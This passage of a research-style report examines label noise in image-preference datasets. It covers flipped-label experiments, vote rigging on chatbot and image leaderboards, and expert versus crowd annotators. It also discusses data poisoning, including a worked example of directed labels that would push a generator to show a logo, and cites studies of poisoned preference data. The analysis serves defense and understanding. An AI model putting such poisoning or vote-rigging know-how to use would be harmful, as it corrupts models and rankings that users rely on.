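| 0% | 0.16 | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 65% | 0.79 | 78% | 80% |
| 20% | 0.00 | 48% | 0.70 | 53% | 60% |
| 30% | −0.05 | 32% | 0.66 | 42% | 40% |

Even with 30% of the labels reversed, fine-tuning improved the model's score from −0.15 to −0.05. Zhang and colleagues point to the negative score at 30% and describe the result as an eventual "total deterioration", but this is an overstatement because zero is not a special threshold on this scale.

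The last column gives a simple prediction based on the first training step, where each wrong label cancels a correct one, which leaves 1 − 2e of the original push. SDXL's results are quite close to this prediction, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 loses more than predicted. SDXL's match could be partly luck, since ImageReward scores don't necessarily rise in proportion to the push.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 also declined on the 400 test prompts from HPD v2, where its score fell from 0.19 to 0.12, 0.04 and −0.03. The effect of small amounts of noise is harder to detect for SDXL. A separate model that scores beauty gave it 5.89 without added flips and 5.90 with 10%.

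Even the row with 0% added flips contains mistakes, because Pick-a-Pic already had some. If its original flip rate was 20%, the total flip rates in the four rows are 20%, 26%, 32% and 38%. They rise by less than the added percentage because some of the added flips correct existing mistakes. The simple prediction for the share of the gain kept stays the same, because 1 − 2e for the combined noise is the product of its values for the original and added flips. But the gain from clean labels could be considerably larger than the experiment shows.

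Zhang and colleagues note that their flips are uniform, whereas real mistakes may depend on things like how hard a pair is to judge. Uniform flips imitate random clicking fairly well, since random clicking ignores the images. They are less like the mistakes of a tired user who clicks through 50 pairs for one prompt, since those all affect the same prompt.

All these scores also come from reward models, so they measure how far the generators moved towards what such models predict people will like. ImageReward was trained on a different set of human labels, so the added flips didn't affect it, but it makes its own mistakes. A test in which people compared the generators' images would be more convincing.

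Language models show a similar pattern. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a dataset about the safety of written answers and tested on unflipped data. Every method got worse as the flip rate rose, and ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to the flipped labels.

*Pref-GRPO* reports a milder effect on FLUX.1-dev, a newer image generator. During training, the generator makes eight images per prompt, and an AI judge compares every pair. Each image's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. Flipping 10% of the judge's decisions lowered the score on a test of how well images follow prompts from 69.46 to 67.92. The score before fine-tuning was 61.30, so the generator kept 81% of its gain. It kept 78% to 82% on three other measures and 95% on a fourth.

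The experiment flipped new decisions by an already trained judge, not the human labels used for training, so the result may not hold for careless human labels. One flip changes an image's reward by a seventh, and the next step uses new images and new decisions. In Diffusion-DPO, however, a wrong label stays in the dataset and is reused on every pass through it.

### Is 10% realistic?

A flip rate of 10% from carelessness alone means that one label in five is a random click. This rate seems plausible for a crowd with some supervision. The paid validators in *Adversarial Nibbler* got 8% of known-answer image questions wrong, and Zhou's players got 17% of the obvious pairs wrong, even after the worst players had left. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests 5% to 20% as a rule of thumb for most real annotation noise. Where people earn rewards for volume and bots can vote, 10%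 could be far too low. If half of Midjourney's rankings really had been random, the flip rate would have been 25%.

Total label noise probably exceeds 10% even in a supervised crowd, because honest mistakes and differences in taste add to careless clicks.

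## Who falsifies preference labels on purpose, and what can they change?

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a case of someone falsifying votes on an image-comparison site to steer the result. But spammers have sent false reports to Gmail's spam filter, and users of a message board have given a news app thousands of one-star ratings. In simulations, a few hundred to a few thousand false votes can change a chatbot's place in a ranking. Image generators are probably most vulnerable on narrow subjects, where false labels have few honest ones to outvote.

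### Motives and known cases

Money is the most obvious motive. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that rankings based on public votes affect which models people use, and therefore a developer's publicity, funding and revenue. A developer could gain by raising its own model's rank or lowering a rival's.

Outsiders could also profit from false labels, because people bet on which company has the best model. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* put trading on AI markets at about $20 million in one month of 2025. These bettors watch LMArena, since renamed Arena, among other sites.

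There is little evidence that anyone has acted on these incentives. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) includes a January 2025 note in which Chatbot Arena, an earlier name for the same site, said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. An anonymous forum user has claimed to have rigged chatbot votes and won bets on the outcome. Nobody has confirmed this, and the site replied that it had protections against such votes.

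Some developers have reportedly distorted LMArena's chatbot ranking in their favor without any false votes. The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* describes a study that found that large companies privately tested many versions of a chatbot on the site and published only the best one. Meta tested at least 27 before it released Llama 4. LMArena disputes the study.

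The evidence is firmer outside AI rankings. Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users' reports of what is and isn't spam. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) counts at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018 in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". He calls them attempts, so they may not have worked. The campaigns are still the closest documented parallel to manipulated preference labels, because the spammers wanted to change what a model learned.

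Other people want to promote a cause. Bursztein also describes how users of the message board 4chan tried to lower the ranking of CNN's app in 2017 with thousands of one-star ratings. No similar campaign on an image site is on record, but one could try to make a politician look better or worse, or promote a style of drawing.

Someone with a cause can also gain by exaggerating their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves this for some existing methods of training on several people's preferences. One of these methods chooses the option that gives the most to whoever benefits least. Suppose Ann values style A at 0.5 and style B at 0.75, while Ben values A at 0.5 and B at 0.375. If both are honest, the method chooses A, because the lowest value is 0.5 for A and 0.375 for B. If Ann pretends that A is worth only 0.25 to her, the method chooses B, and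 she gets 0.75. The proof shows that Ann has a reason to lie, but it doesn't show that real annotators lie in this way.

Manipulated labels can be hard to tell apart from honest differences in taste. Someone who always picks anime images because they want every generator to draw anime may leave exactly the same record as someone who picks them because they prefer anime.

Vandals want a bad result but don't care which one. A vandal who always picks the worse image adds twice as many wrong labels as someone who clicks at random. AI Horde warned that some ratings might be malicious but gives no figure for them.

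Finally, someone could try to plant a specific behavior in a model. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) showed in experiments that poisoned preference data can do this to an image generator, but it assumes the attacker has access to the labeling process.

### Why directed votes do more harm than random ones

Random clicks only dilute the honest majority's votes, but directed votes all push the result the same way. When few people have voted on a subject, a small number of directed votes can outweigh all the others.

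Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, each with one label. In 1,000 of them, the main difference is that one image shows a soft-drink logo and the other doesn't. Honest voters reject the logo 700 times and choose it 300 times. Now someone adds 500 labels on similar pairs, equal to 0.5% of the original dataset:

| Labels on the logo | For | Against | Share for | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest labels only | 300 | 700 | 30% | −0.85 |
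| 500 random labels added | 550 | 950 | 37% | −0.55 |
| 500 labels for the logo added | 800 | 700 | 53% | +0.13 |

The last column gives the Bradley–Terry score of an image with the logo minus that of the same image without it. The random labels shrink the gap, but the image without the logo still scores higher. To reverse that order, more than 450 of the 500 random clicks would have to favor the logo, which is practically impossible. The directed labels do reverse it, and 401 of them would have been enough.

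Fine-tuning can amplify a gap as small as 0.13. With β = 0.1, the formula for the best possible generator divides the odds of drawing the logo by about 4,800 if all the labels are honest, and by about 240 with the random labels added. With the directed labels, it multiplies the odds by 3.8, so the logo would appear more often than before fine-tuning even though most honest voters disliked it.

Reversing a majority takes fewer false labels if they replace honest ones instead of adding to them. This could happen if a company paid a dishonest annotator to label a fixed set of pairs. Changing 201 labels from "against" to "for" would turn 700 against and 300 for into 499 against and 501 for.

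Attackers need far more false labels to change a preference that many honest people have voted on than one that few have. If 50,000 pairs compare a sharp image with a blurry one, and people choose the sharp one 90% of the time, a campaign for blur would need to add more than 40,000 labels to win a majority. Making a generator worse at everything is therefore much harder than changing how it draws one logo.

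This example considers the logo in isolation, but a reward model learns from all its pairs together. If people mark down advertising in other images, their labels may lower the logo's score again. The false labels could also raise the scores of other logos. The size of both effects depends on how the network represents logos, so the count of 401 is only a rough guide.

### How many votes change a chatbot ranking?

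Most measurements of vote manipulation are of chatbot rankings. Researchers take a site's published votes, add or change some, and recalculate the ranking.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that if 10% of votes were poor, whether apathetic or adversarial, a chatbot's rank could change by as many as five places. They used about 55,000 votes on 64 chatbots and tracked the ranks of three chatbots. When random votes replaced 10% of the real ones, one chatbot rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed 21st.

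With 10% directed votes, all three chatbots rose, from 21st to 17th, from 36th to 29th and from 39th to 28th. The last two moved more than the five places given in the paper's summary. The two tests may differ in size, because Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of all votes in the random test but describe the directed 10% both as a share of all votes and as a share of votes on the promoted chatbot. The difference in the direction of the effects is therefore clearer than the difference in their size. Random votes helped one chatbot and hurt another, while directed votes helped each chatbot they were meant to promote.

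Two studies from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning estimated how many votes a campaign would need to change a chatbot ranking. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested their method on about 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of new votes could improve a chatbot's rank. Huang and colleagues estimated that altering the ranking would take roughly a thousand votes.

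The number of votes needed varies a lot from chatbot to chatbot. Huang and colleagues simulated eight one-place moves among the top five, and six took fewer than 1,000 votes. The easiest took 163, while pushing the third-placed chatbot down to fourth took 3,125. That chatbot was harder to move because it already had 77,509 votes, far more than its neighbors. Near the bottom of the ranking, where chatbots had fewer votes, one could climb four places with 381.

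Fleisig and colleagues got similar results with a newer set of about 100,000 votes. Manipulating less than 2% of the votes, or about 2,000, could raise many chatbots two or three places. The team could raise a chatbot by as many as 45 places by combining several kinds of manipulation. They argue that this happens because a Bradley–Terry ranking behaves like the Borda count, an election rule long known to be open to tactical voting.

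Some rankings are so close that removing a few votes can change the leader. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed the top-ranked chatbot by removing 2 of 57,477 votes. In both votes, the leader had lost to a much weaker chatbot. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would almost never have this effect. The leader was much harder to change on MT-bench, a test with 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, where the researchers had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes.

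### From chatbot rankings to image generators

The ranking risk also applies to image models. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* that anonymity protects image models even less than it protects chatbots.

Image sites can also be small. *GenAI Arena* (Jiang, Ku and colleagues, 2024) collected just over 9,000 votes in seven months across image generation, image editing and video. A thousand false votes would have been about a tenth of the total. In October 2024 the site's top two image generators were 8 points apart, so the leader would win about 51% of their direct comparisons. The uncertainty on either score was larger than that gap, so it was unclear which generator was better even if every vote was honest.

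These vote counts don't apply to fine-tuning, though. A ranking changes as soon as one score passes another, however narrowly. But if false votes raise a style's score very slightly, the generator's pictures also change very slightly, unless β is small enough to amplify the difference. A thousand votes that change first place in a ranking might make no visible difference to a generator trained on the same data.

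False votes cast to influence a ranking can still end up in training data. Ban and colleagues trained their reward model on 5 million votes from Arena, a site that also publishes a ranking. If someone had cast 1,000 false votes there to promote one company's generator, the reward model would have learned from them too. Those votes would make up only 0.02% of the data and would probably have little effect if they covered many subjects, but they could matter much more if they all concerned a single rare subject.

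A developer might not notice the second case. A campaign about one logo would barely change an average score like those in the flipping experiments, because few of the test prompts would involve a logo. The developer would have to test prompts about the campaign's subject to detect its effect.

More image generators are exposed to this risk than in 2023, because more of them learn from preferences. Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 well-known image models and found that none had reported training on preferences before May 2025, but every one with a public technical report since August 2025 had done so. But some of these models, such as Qwen-Image, didn't rely on labels from the public.

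### What platforms do about it

Before researchers began to simulate attacks on it, Chatbot Arena already blocked bots, limited how many votes could come from one internet address in a day, and looked for users whose votes differed sharply from the usual pattern. Huang and colleagues told the site about their findings in August 2024 and worked with its developers on further measures, including logins and an extra test to tell people from bots. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues still managed to submit automated votes on the live site, though they chose only ties to avoid contaminating the data.

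Defenses mainly make manipulation more expensive. Huang and colleagues estimate that changing the ranking would cost about $440 if a site had no protection. Limiting the votes per account means a campaign needs many accounts, and requiring a phone number or an established email address for each one raises the cost further. They don't think a site can stop a campaign that has enough money to hire people to vote.

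Some measures also burden honest users. People may behave differently if they have to log in, and a strict limit on votes excludes enthusiasts. Huang and colleagues also tested adding random noise to the published scores. This made false voters easier to detect, but too much noise put the models in the wrong order.

Honest people often disagree with each other, so frequent disagreement with the majority doesn't prove bad faith. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to judge chatbots' answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and unlimited time. Agreement among the students was low on every criterion and worse than chance on some comparisons. On such questions, a disagreement filter strict enough to catch false votes would also remove many sincere ones. Known-answer tests don't solve this, because they can show whether someone notices a blurry face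 but not how that person plans to vote on images with a logo.

Bursztein recommends preventing any small group of users from supplying a large share of the training data. Pick-a-Pic's limit of 1,000 interactions per user did this for the dataset as a whole. But the 500 false labels in the logo example fit within that limit, yet make up a third of the labels on the logo. A developer worried about campaigns should therefore also limit each user's share of the labels on any one subject.

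A site can also slow down targeted voting by choosing the pairs itself. Pick-a-Pic's users wrote their own prompts, so someone could have used every vote on a favorite subject. If a site hands out pairs at random and 1% of them involve the logo, a voter has to go through about 50,000 pairs to reach 500 relevant ones. At 5 seconds per pair, that takes 69 hours instead of 42 minutes. The drawback, which Kirstain and colleagues wanted to avoid, is that people then judge images for prompts they didn't write.

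GenAI Arena discards a vote if the model's identity is revealed during the comparison, which makes it harder to favor a particular company. Hiding the model is less useful against a voter who wants more logos in images, because the voter can still see which images have them.

Developers can also check the fine-tuned model before they release it. For spam filters, Bursztein suggests comparing each new version with the previous one and keeping a fixed set of examples that every new version must get right. For an image generator, the examples could be prompts about brands, politicians and other likely targets. If logos start to appear in street scenes after fine-tuning, the developer can look at the labels that led to the change.

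Hiring annotators keeps anonymous campaigns out, but it gives each person more influence. HPD v2 had 50 labelers, so each supplied about 2% of the labels on average, compared with less than 0.02% for an average Pick-a-Pic user. A single dishonest contractor could therefore do as much damage as a hundred dishonest volunteers, although contractors risk losing their jobs and, in HPD v2's case, checkers reviewed their work.

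## Do people with more artistic or technical knowledge give better labels?

Specialist knowledge helps people notice more in an image, but it doesn't always make their labels better for training a model. Studying art changes what people like, though sometimes only slightly. Technical knowledge of common generation faults, such as extra fingers or garbled lettering, helps annotators catch real mistakes, and they can learn much of it from examples. Even skilled annotators can't know exactly what someone else wanted from a prompt.

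Researchers use the word "expert" loosely when they describe datasets. Wu and colleagues used it for annotators without art training. Ma and colleagues used it for HPDv3's annotators, who included college students, freelancers, teachers and engineers as well as artists. The "human experts" in the Pick-a-Pic paper were friends and colleagues of the researchers.

### Artistic training

Ma and colleagues used artists mainly to screen other annotators. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs of images and reached 80% "convergence", the loosely defined measure of agreement discussed earlier. To qualify, each candidate annotator then had to match the artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn at random from the 600.

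This test stops nearly all random clickers, who would pass only 0.6% of the time. It is much less accurate at sorting careful people by how often they agree with the artists. Someone who would match the artists on 80% of all 600 pairs passes 63% of the time, and someone who would match them on 70% passes 24% of the time. If "80% convergence" means that a typical artist matched the panel's answer on 80% of pairs, more than a third of such artists would fail the test.

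Passing also doesn't guarantee careful work afterwards. In two sample records that Ma and colleagues published, the fastest annotators took 1.3 and 0.9 seconds, which is long enough to form an impression of two pictures but not to read a prompt and count fingers.

The entry test selects people who agree with artists, but it doesn't test whether artists see something that others miss. Psychologists have studied that question mostly with paintings. In *Eye Movement Correlates of Expertise in Visual Arts*, Francuz, Zaniewski and colleagues (2018) asked 23 students of art or art history and 19 students of other subjects to choose the more pleasing of two versions of a painting. One was the original. In the other, a painter had changed the color, brightness, size or position of some elements to spoil the composition slightly, moderately or severely.

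The art students chose the original more often than the other students did, and their accuracy rose as the damage grew. The other students did no better on badly damaged paintings than on slightly damaged ones. The art students also did better than the others on little-known paintings, so they weren't just recognizing famous originals.

This is good evidence that art students are more sensitive to composition, but the study assumes that the original is always the better picture. One of the study's authors made the changes and had also painted half the pictures in the main analysis. Education was an imperfect guide too, since some art students preferred spoiled versions. The conditions were much more favorable than on a voting website. Participants had unlimited time, had already looked at every version, and spent an average of more than two hours on the experiment.

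Color gives a clearer example of how training can change taste. In *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images*, Reymond, Pelowski and colleagues (2020) increased the color saturation of 16 paintings by 50% to 80%. On a scale from 0 to 100, 72 psychology students liked the altered versions slightly more than the originals, at 49.4 against 46.5. Among 75 students of art history or design, liking did not differ significantly, at 49.2 for the altered versions and 49.8 for the originals, but these students found the altered versions more confusing.

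The psychology students' preference is small but consistent, and fine-tuning can amplify such a preference. Ma and colleagues may have seen an example of this. They repeatedly generated images, picked the one a reward model scored highest, and used it as the starting point for the next round. When the reward model was PickScore, the images ended up with excessive color saturation. PickScore could have exaggerated a preference that its annotators barely had, so this doesn't show that untrained users caused the problem. Ma and colleagues were also comparing PickScore with their own reward model.

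Reymond and colleagues found that the art and design students rated paintings less consistently than the psychology students. Each student rated each painting once after seeing it for a tenth of a second and again with unlimited time. For the original paintings, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.69 for the art and design students and 0.83 for the psychology students. This suggests that a quick label is a less reliable guide to the considered opinion of a trained viewer than to that of an untrained one. The art and design students also spent longer on each picture, about 62 seconds compared with 45, so they may have changed their minds because they found more to consider.

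Some reactions don't seem to depend on training. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* found that experts and novices differed in how beautiful they found artworks and how much they liked them, but rated the pleasantness and intensity of their emotions similarly. This result gives a developer no reason to hire artists to label images if the aim is only to make pictures that move people.

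Training also matters less when one option is much better. In *PrefGen* (2025), both experts and 50 crowd workers preferred a method for tailoring images to a user's taste over the same rival methods. In 900 comparisons, the crowd workers chose it 97% of the time over one rival and more than 88% of the time over the others. The paper suggests that crowd workers rely more on obvious features such as color and style. If so, those features led them to the same conclusion as the experts here.

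Graphic design is a harder test, because a poster can be attractive and still have badly spaced type. For *TASTE* (2026), Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues hired ten professional designers to compare designs from four recent image generators, including GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana 2. Two panels of five designers judged different qualities. On average, PickScore agreed with the panel majority less than 55% of the time, as did the second version of Wu and colleagues' reward model and a widely used aesthetic scorer. A small network trained on the designers' choices predicted 61% of pairs correctly.

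The study had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether ordinary annotators can judge design. The older reward models learned mostly from photographs and illustrations, so they might have failed on posters even if designers had labeled their training data. Even with training, the 20 professional designers in *DesignPref* (2025) often disagreed about which of two app screens was better.

Zhu and colleagues found that typography and the placement of elements gave about twice as strong a signal as color harmony. This is likely because a designer can check a prompt's layout or spelling, while color harmony depends more on taste. Expert labels are probably most useful for qualities that can be checked.

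### Typical generation faults

People don't always need artistic training to spot faults in a generated image, but artists seem to be better at it. *Organic or Diffused* (2024) showed people 20 images each and asked whether a person or an AI had made them. Ordinary users were right 59% of the time, professional artists 75% and 13 well-known artists 83%. The generators, which included SDXL, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 6, are now old.

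The professional artists often mentioned hands, hair, eyes and lines, and details such as armor that should have been symmetrical. The well-known artists also caught mistakes that take knowledge of materials to spot. In one supposed watercolor, white lay over dark paint, which isn't possible with transparent watercolor.

Part of the gap may come from effort. The 3,803 professional artists were volunteers who cared about the subject, and they spent longer on each image than the 177 ordinary users, who were paid. Expert knowledge also caused some false alarms. The 13 well-known artists labeled 21% of the human-made pictures as AI-generated, and they later explained that they had taken human artists' mistakes, such as a window latch's slightly misplaced shadow, for signs of AI.

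The task also differed from preference labeling. Someone may notice that a watercolor effect is physically impossible and still prefer the picture, and a person who wants a nice birthday card has no reason to mind.

In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had 27 trained annotators mark defects in about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic, such as distorted bodies, missing or extra limbs, misshapen objects and nonsensical text. Only about 10% of the images had no defects. If defects were spread independently across images, about 81% of pairs would have had defects in both images, and only 18% would have had them in just one.

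Liang and colleagues then compared PickScore's scores with the trained annotators' ratings. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship:

| Rating by trained annotators | Correlation with PickScore |
|---|---|
| Match with the prompt | 0.35 |
| Beauty | 0.13 |
| Freedom from visible faults | 0.01 |

PickScore's scores were therefore almost no help in telling whether an image had visible faults. CLIP, the type of network behind PickScore, can learn this to some extent. When Liang and colleagues trained a CLIP model on their annotators' ratings, its scores correlated with freedom from faults at 0.39.

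One explanation is that Pick-a-Pic's users overlooked the faults, or saw them and didn't care. Another is that most pairs had no image without faults, so the labels contained little information about them. The comparison may also understate PickScore's ability, because it was trained to compare images made for the same prompt, while these correlations cover images for many different prompts. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that a developer shouldn't rely on PickScore to remove extra fingers.

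The trained annotators worked much more slowly than people who only pick a winner. Three people examined each image, and the project took about 3,000 hours, or a little over three minutes per examination. The annotators followed written definitions, each with 4 to 10 examples. Training also biased them toward marking more faults on faces and hands than necessary, and Liang and colleagues had to give them frequent feedback to correct this.

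Even professionals can differ widely in how readily they flag a fault. The designers hired by Zhu and colleagues also marked "hallucinations", elements that the prompt didn't call for. Individual designers saw major hallucinations in anywhere from 3% to 26% of images. Most of the disagreement was about whether an image had a minor problem or none, so giving designers a shared set of examples might help more than hiring more experienced ones.

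Instructions can't supply all the knowledge that annotators need, though. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) compared two annotators, one who had led workshops with members of a community and one who had no contact with them. Both used the same written criteria to judge whether images of the community's artifacts were appropriate, yet they sometimes interpreted even simple wording differently. Adding a phrase such as "at least one section" would have prevented one mistake, but only someone who knows the artifact well would notice that the phrase is missing.

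### What the prompt's author wanted

Suppose someone types "a dragon in a library" because they want a picture for a child's bedroom. One image shows a magnificent, terrifying dragon and the other shows a plainer, friendly one. An artist might choose the first because it is better drawn, but the user wants the second, which the artist can't tell from the prompt.

Kirstain et al. tested how well other people could guess users' choices. The researchers' friends and colleagues, whom the paper calls "human experts", saw prompts and image pairs from the test set and tried to pick the same image as the original user, or declare a tie. A correct answer earned one point, or half a point if only the user or only the guesser declared a tie. The friends and colleagues scored 68.0%, compared with 70.5% for PickScore and 56.8% for random guessing.

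Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result "superhuman", but explain that the experts it beat knew nothing about the user's context, idea or motivation. We can learn little about skill from this comparison, because the experts weren't selected for knowledge of art or of faults in generated images, and even a highly skilled artist would have had to guess what each user had in mind.

Three other factors limit what the 2.5-point gap can show. PickScore had trained on more than half a million choices by Pick-a-Pic users, so it had learned what they tend to like. The researchers also tuned how readily it predicted a tie, while people used their own judgment. With 500 test examples, chance alone could move either score by up to about 4 points.

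The test also counts every original label as correct. If 20% of users had clicked the wrong image, an annotator who always picked the image the user really wanted would score only 80%, leaving ties aside. A low score can therefore mean that the annotator lacks skill or misunderstood the user, or that the user clicked carelessly.

The knowledge of the person who wrote the prompt helps with only some mistakes. Someone who asked for a friendly dragon knows which mood is right, but may not notice that one of the dragons has five legs. The best label for that pair would come from the prompt's writer after someone had pointed out the extra leg.

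### Why more votes don't remove shared mistakes

People who lack the relevant knowledge can turn a majority against the better image because, unlike people who click at random, many of them make the same mistake. If a polished image has a subtle flaw and a plainer image is correct, everyone who misses the flaw has a reason to choose the polished one.

Suppose each annotator spots the flaw with probability 0.4, independently of the others. Those who spot it choose the correct picture, and the rest choose the polished one. A single annotator is right 40% of the time, but a majority vote of nine annotators is right only about 27% of the time. If the probability is 0.7 instead, the majority vote is right about 90% of the time.

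It also matters what people do when they miss the flaw. If the two pictures look equally good apart from it, these people have no reason to favor either one and effectively guess. Half of them then happen to choose the correct picture, which raises a single annotator's chance of being right from 0.4 to 0.7:

| Chance of spotting the flaw | People who miss it | One annotator right | Majority of 9 right | Majority of 99 right |
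|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | choose the polished picture | 40% | 27% | 2% |
| 0.4 | guess | 70% | 90% | over 99% |
| 0.7 | choose the polished picture | 70% | 90% | over 99% |

The annotators in the first two rows have the same knowledge, but votes fail in the first row because the flawed image also has something attractive about it. This is a particular risk with image generators, which can produce a picture with beautiful lighting and texture but the wrong number of fingers.

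A reward model trained on many labels like those in the first row would score the flawed picture 0.41 points higher. With β = 0.1, the formula for the best possible generator then multiplies the odds of producing the flawed picture instead of the correct one by about 58. More labels of the same kind would make the reward model's estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

PickScore may have learned something like this. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that it often chose more attractive images than an untuned CLIP model did, sometimes even when they matched the prompt less well. But Liang and colleagues' correlations suggest that PickScore responds more to the match with the prompt than to beauty. It probably doesn't generally put looks first, but it can when both images roughly fit the prompt.

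Filters based on agreement can make shared mistakes worse. Suppose the more polished of two pictures has a flaw that only one annotator in ten spots, and everyone else chooses it. At least eight of nine annotators will then vote for it 77% of the time, so a filter that keeps only near-unanimous pairs would keep most of these mistakes. Removing annotators who often disagree with the majority could remove the people who noticed the flaw.

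Well-informed annotators can help if there are enough of them to change the vote. If ordinary annotators spot the flaw with probability 0.4 and trained ones with probability 0.9, trained annotators have to supply more than 20% of the labels for the correct picture to win on average, and 60% to raise the average probability of spotting the flaw to 0.7. Telling everyone what to look for also raises each annotator's chance of spotting the flaw, and may be cheaper than using trained annotators.

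### Should ordinary users decide?

There is a good case for leaving the choice to ordinary users. If a generator is for the general public, the developer wants it to learn the public's preferences, and an artist's disapproval doesn't make those preferences wrong. The psychology students who preferred stronger colors simply liked those pictures better, and hadn't overlooked anything.

Screening annotators by their agreement with experts can hide the difference between missing defects and having different taste. Under the HPDv3 entry test, someone who misses obvious defects and someone who sees them but likes brighter colors may both fail, because both disagree with the artists. The annotators who pass are more likely to share the artists' taste. A pool selected for agreement with 20 artists may not represent consumers well, although Ma and colleagues say that their annotators represent "fashion-conscious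 consumers" and point out that 89% were between 18 and 40.

Chatbots provide a useful comparison, because a written answer can contain errors that experts can check. In 2024, Chatbot Arena's team had graduate students relabel a random sample of the site's votes. The students checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per comparison. This is how often the different judges agreed:

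| Chatbots compared | Users and first expert | Users and second expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The team concluded that the votes were of decent quality and that the gap between users and experts came mostly from users' mistakes, such as overlooked factual errors. The first row fits this explanation well, since the experts agreed with each other much more than with users. But in the second row, one expert agreed more with users than with the other expert.

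The experts also favored GPT-4-Turbo more strongly than users did. It won 81% of comparisons with Llama-2-13B according to users, and 87% and 89% according to the two experts. Users may have missed Llama's errors, but random clicks would also lower GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, so the check doesn't show whether users believed false statements or never read them.

These figures don't carry over directly to images, because people can settle many disputes about facts with a search engine but can't use one to decide which dragon is more beautiful. For images, the closest equivalent to looking up a fact is checking fingers, spelling or the number of objects, and experts should have the clearest advantage in those checks.

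Pointing out a flaw and letting the annotator choose again can help separate missing knowledge from taste. If they switch, the first label was a mistake by their own standards. If they still prefer, for example, a picture of someone with six fingers on one hand, perhaps because the face is much better, the label is a real preference. A developer might still want to remove the extra finger, but that would overrule the annotator's preference rather than correct a mistake.

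Expert labels are also expensive, which limits how many a developer can use. Zhu and colleagues hired designers at about $90 an hour. Based on one panel's hours, each comparison took about 24 seconds and cost about 60 cents. A million such labels would cost about $600,000.

More detailed checks take longer still. For *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), 15 people with professional experience in photography, AI-generated images and visual quality tagged images with detailed categories. Each handled at most 30 images a day to avoid fatigue, and at least three others reviewed every annotation. At that pace, the 15 specialists would need about six years, working every day, to cover a million images. It therefore makes sense to reserve specialists for flaws that ordinary annotators tend to miss, and to ask ordinary users which of two images without such flaws they prefer.

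## How much of the disagreement is a real difference in taste?

Lasting differences in taste probably cause a little less than half of the disagreement between careful people about which of two images is better. Most of the rest arises because the same person doesn't always make the same choice. This estimate is rough because it comes from ratings of faces and abstract paintings. Nobody appears to have published how often people make the same choice when shown the same pair of generated images twice. Other studies have predicted people's choices from their earlier ones, so personal taste does affect image labels, but these studies don't show how much.

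### Asking the same person twice

Unlike a careless click, a person's taste lasts and shows in their other choices. Someone who picks the darker of two images of castles today because they like dark images should pick it again next week, and will probably prefer darker forest images too.

With only one vote per person, we can't tell differences in taste from indecision. Zhang and colleagues present the pair on which 25 people split 18 to 7 as a case of subjective taste. Perhaps seven people really prefer the picture on the right and would choose it again next week. But the same split could arise if all 25 were torn and each picked the left picture 72% of the time. In that case, about ten of them would change their answer if asked again.

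Repeat questions make it possible to divide up the disagreement. Suppose two people choose different images on a share D of pairs, and one person asked twice contradicts themselves on a share W. If everyone had the same taste, D would equal W, because a second person would be no different from the first person on another day. Therefore

D − W = disagreement from lasting differences between people

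ImageReward's annotators disagreed with each other on 34.7% of pairs. If each annotator also changed their own answer on 20% of pairs when they saw them again (a figure made up for illustration), the remaining 14.7 percentage points would come from lasting differences between annotators.

Comparing how well people agree with themselves and with each other can show whether a question has a common answer. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people judged the same faces twice. For gender, a person's two sets of answers correlated at 0.87 and two different people's answers at 0.79, so nearly all the stable variation in answers was shared between people. For how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, so people were fairly consistent with themselves but agreed much less with each other.

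Lasting differences can also come from missed flaws or bad faith. Someone who never notices sixth fingers will overlook them again next week, and someone campaigning for a logo will choose it every time. People can also change their minds without making a mistake. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) found that some people switched sides when they saw the same or a similar pair of app screens again. They suggest that a person may notice the layout at one moment and the colors at the next. A trainer with only one label can't tell whether the person who gave it was ambivalent or careless.

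### Shared and private taste

Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, applied this test to ratings of single images. He had 31 people rate 77 black-and-white photographs of faces for attractiveness from 1 to 7, then rate them all again a week later. He split the variation in the ratings into shared taste, private taste and error. If most people rate one face higher than another, that is shared taste. If Anne gives a face a 7 both times while the average is 5, that is private taste. If she gives it a 7 one week and a 4 the next, most of the change counts as error.

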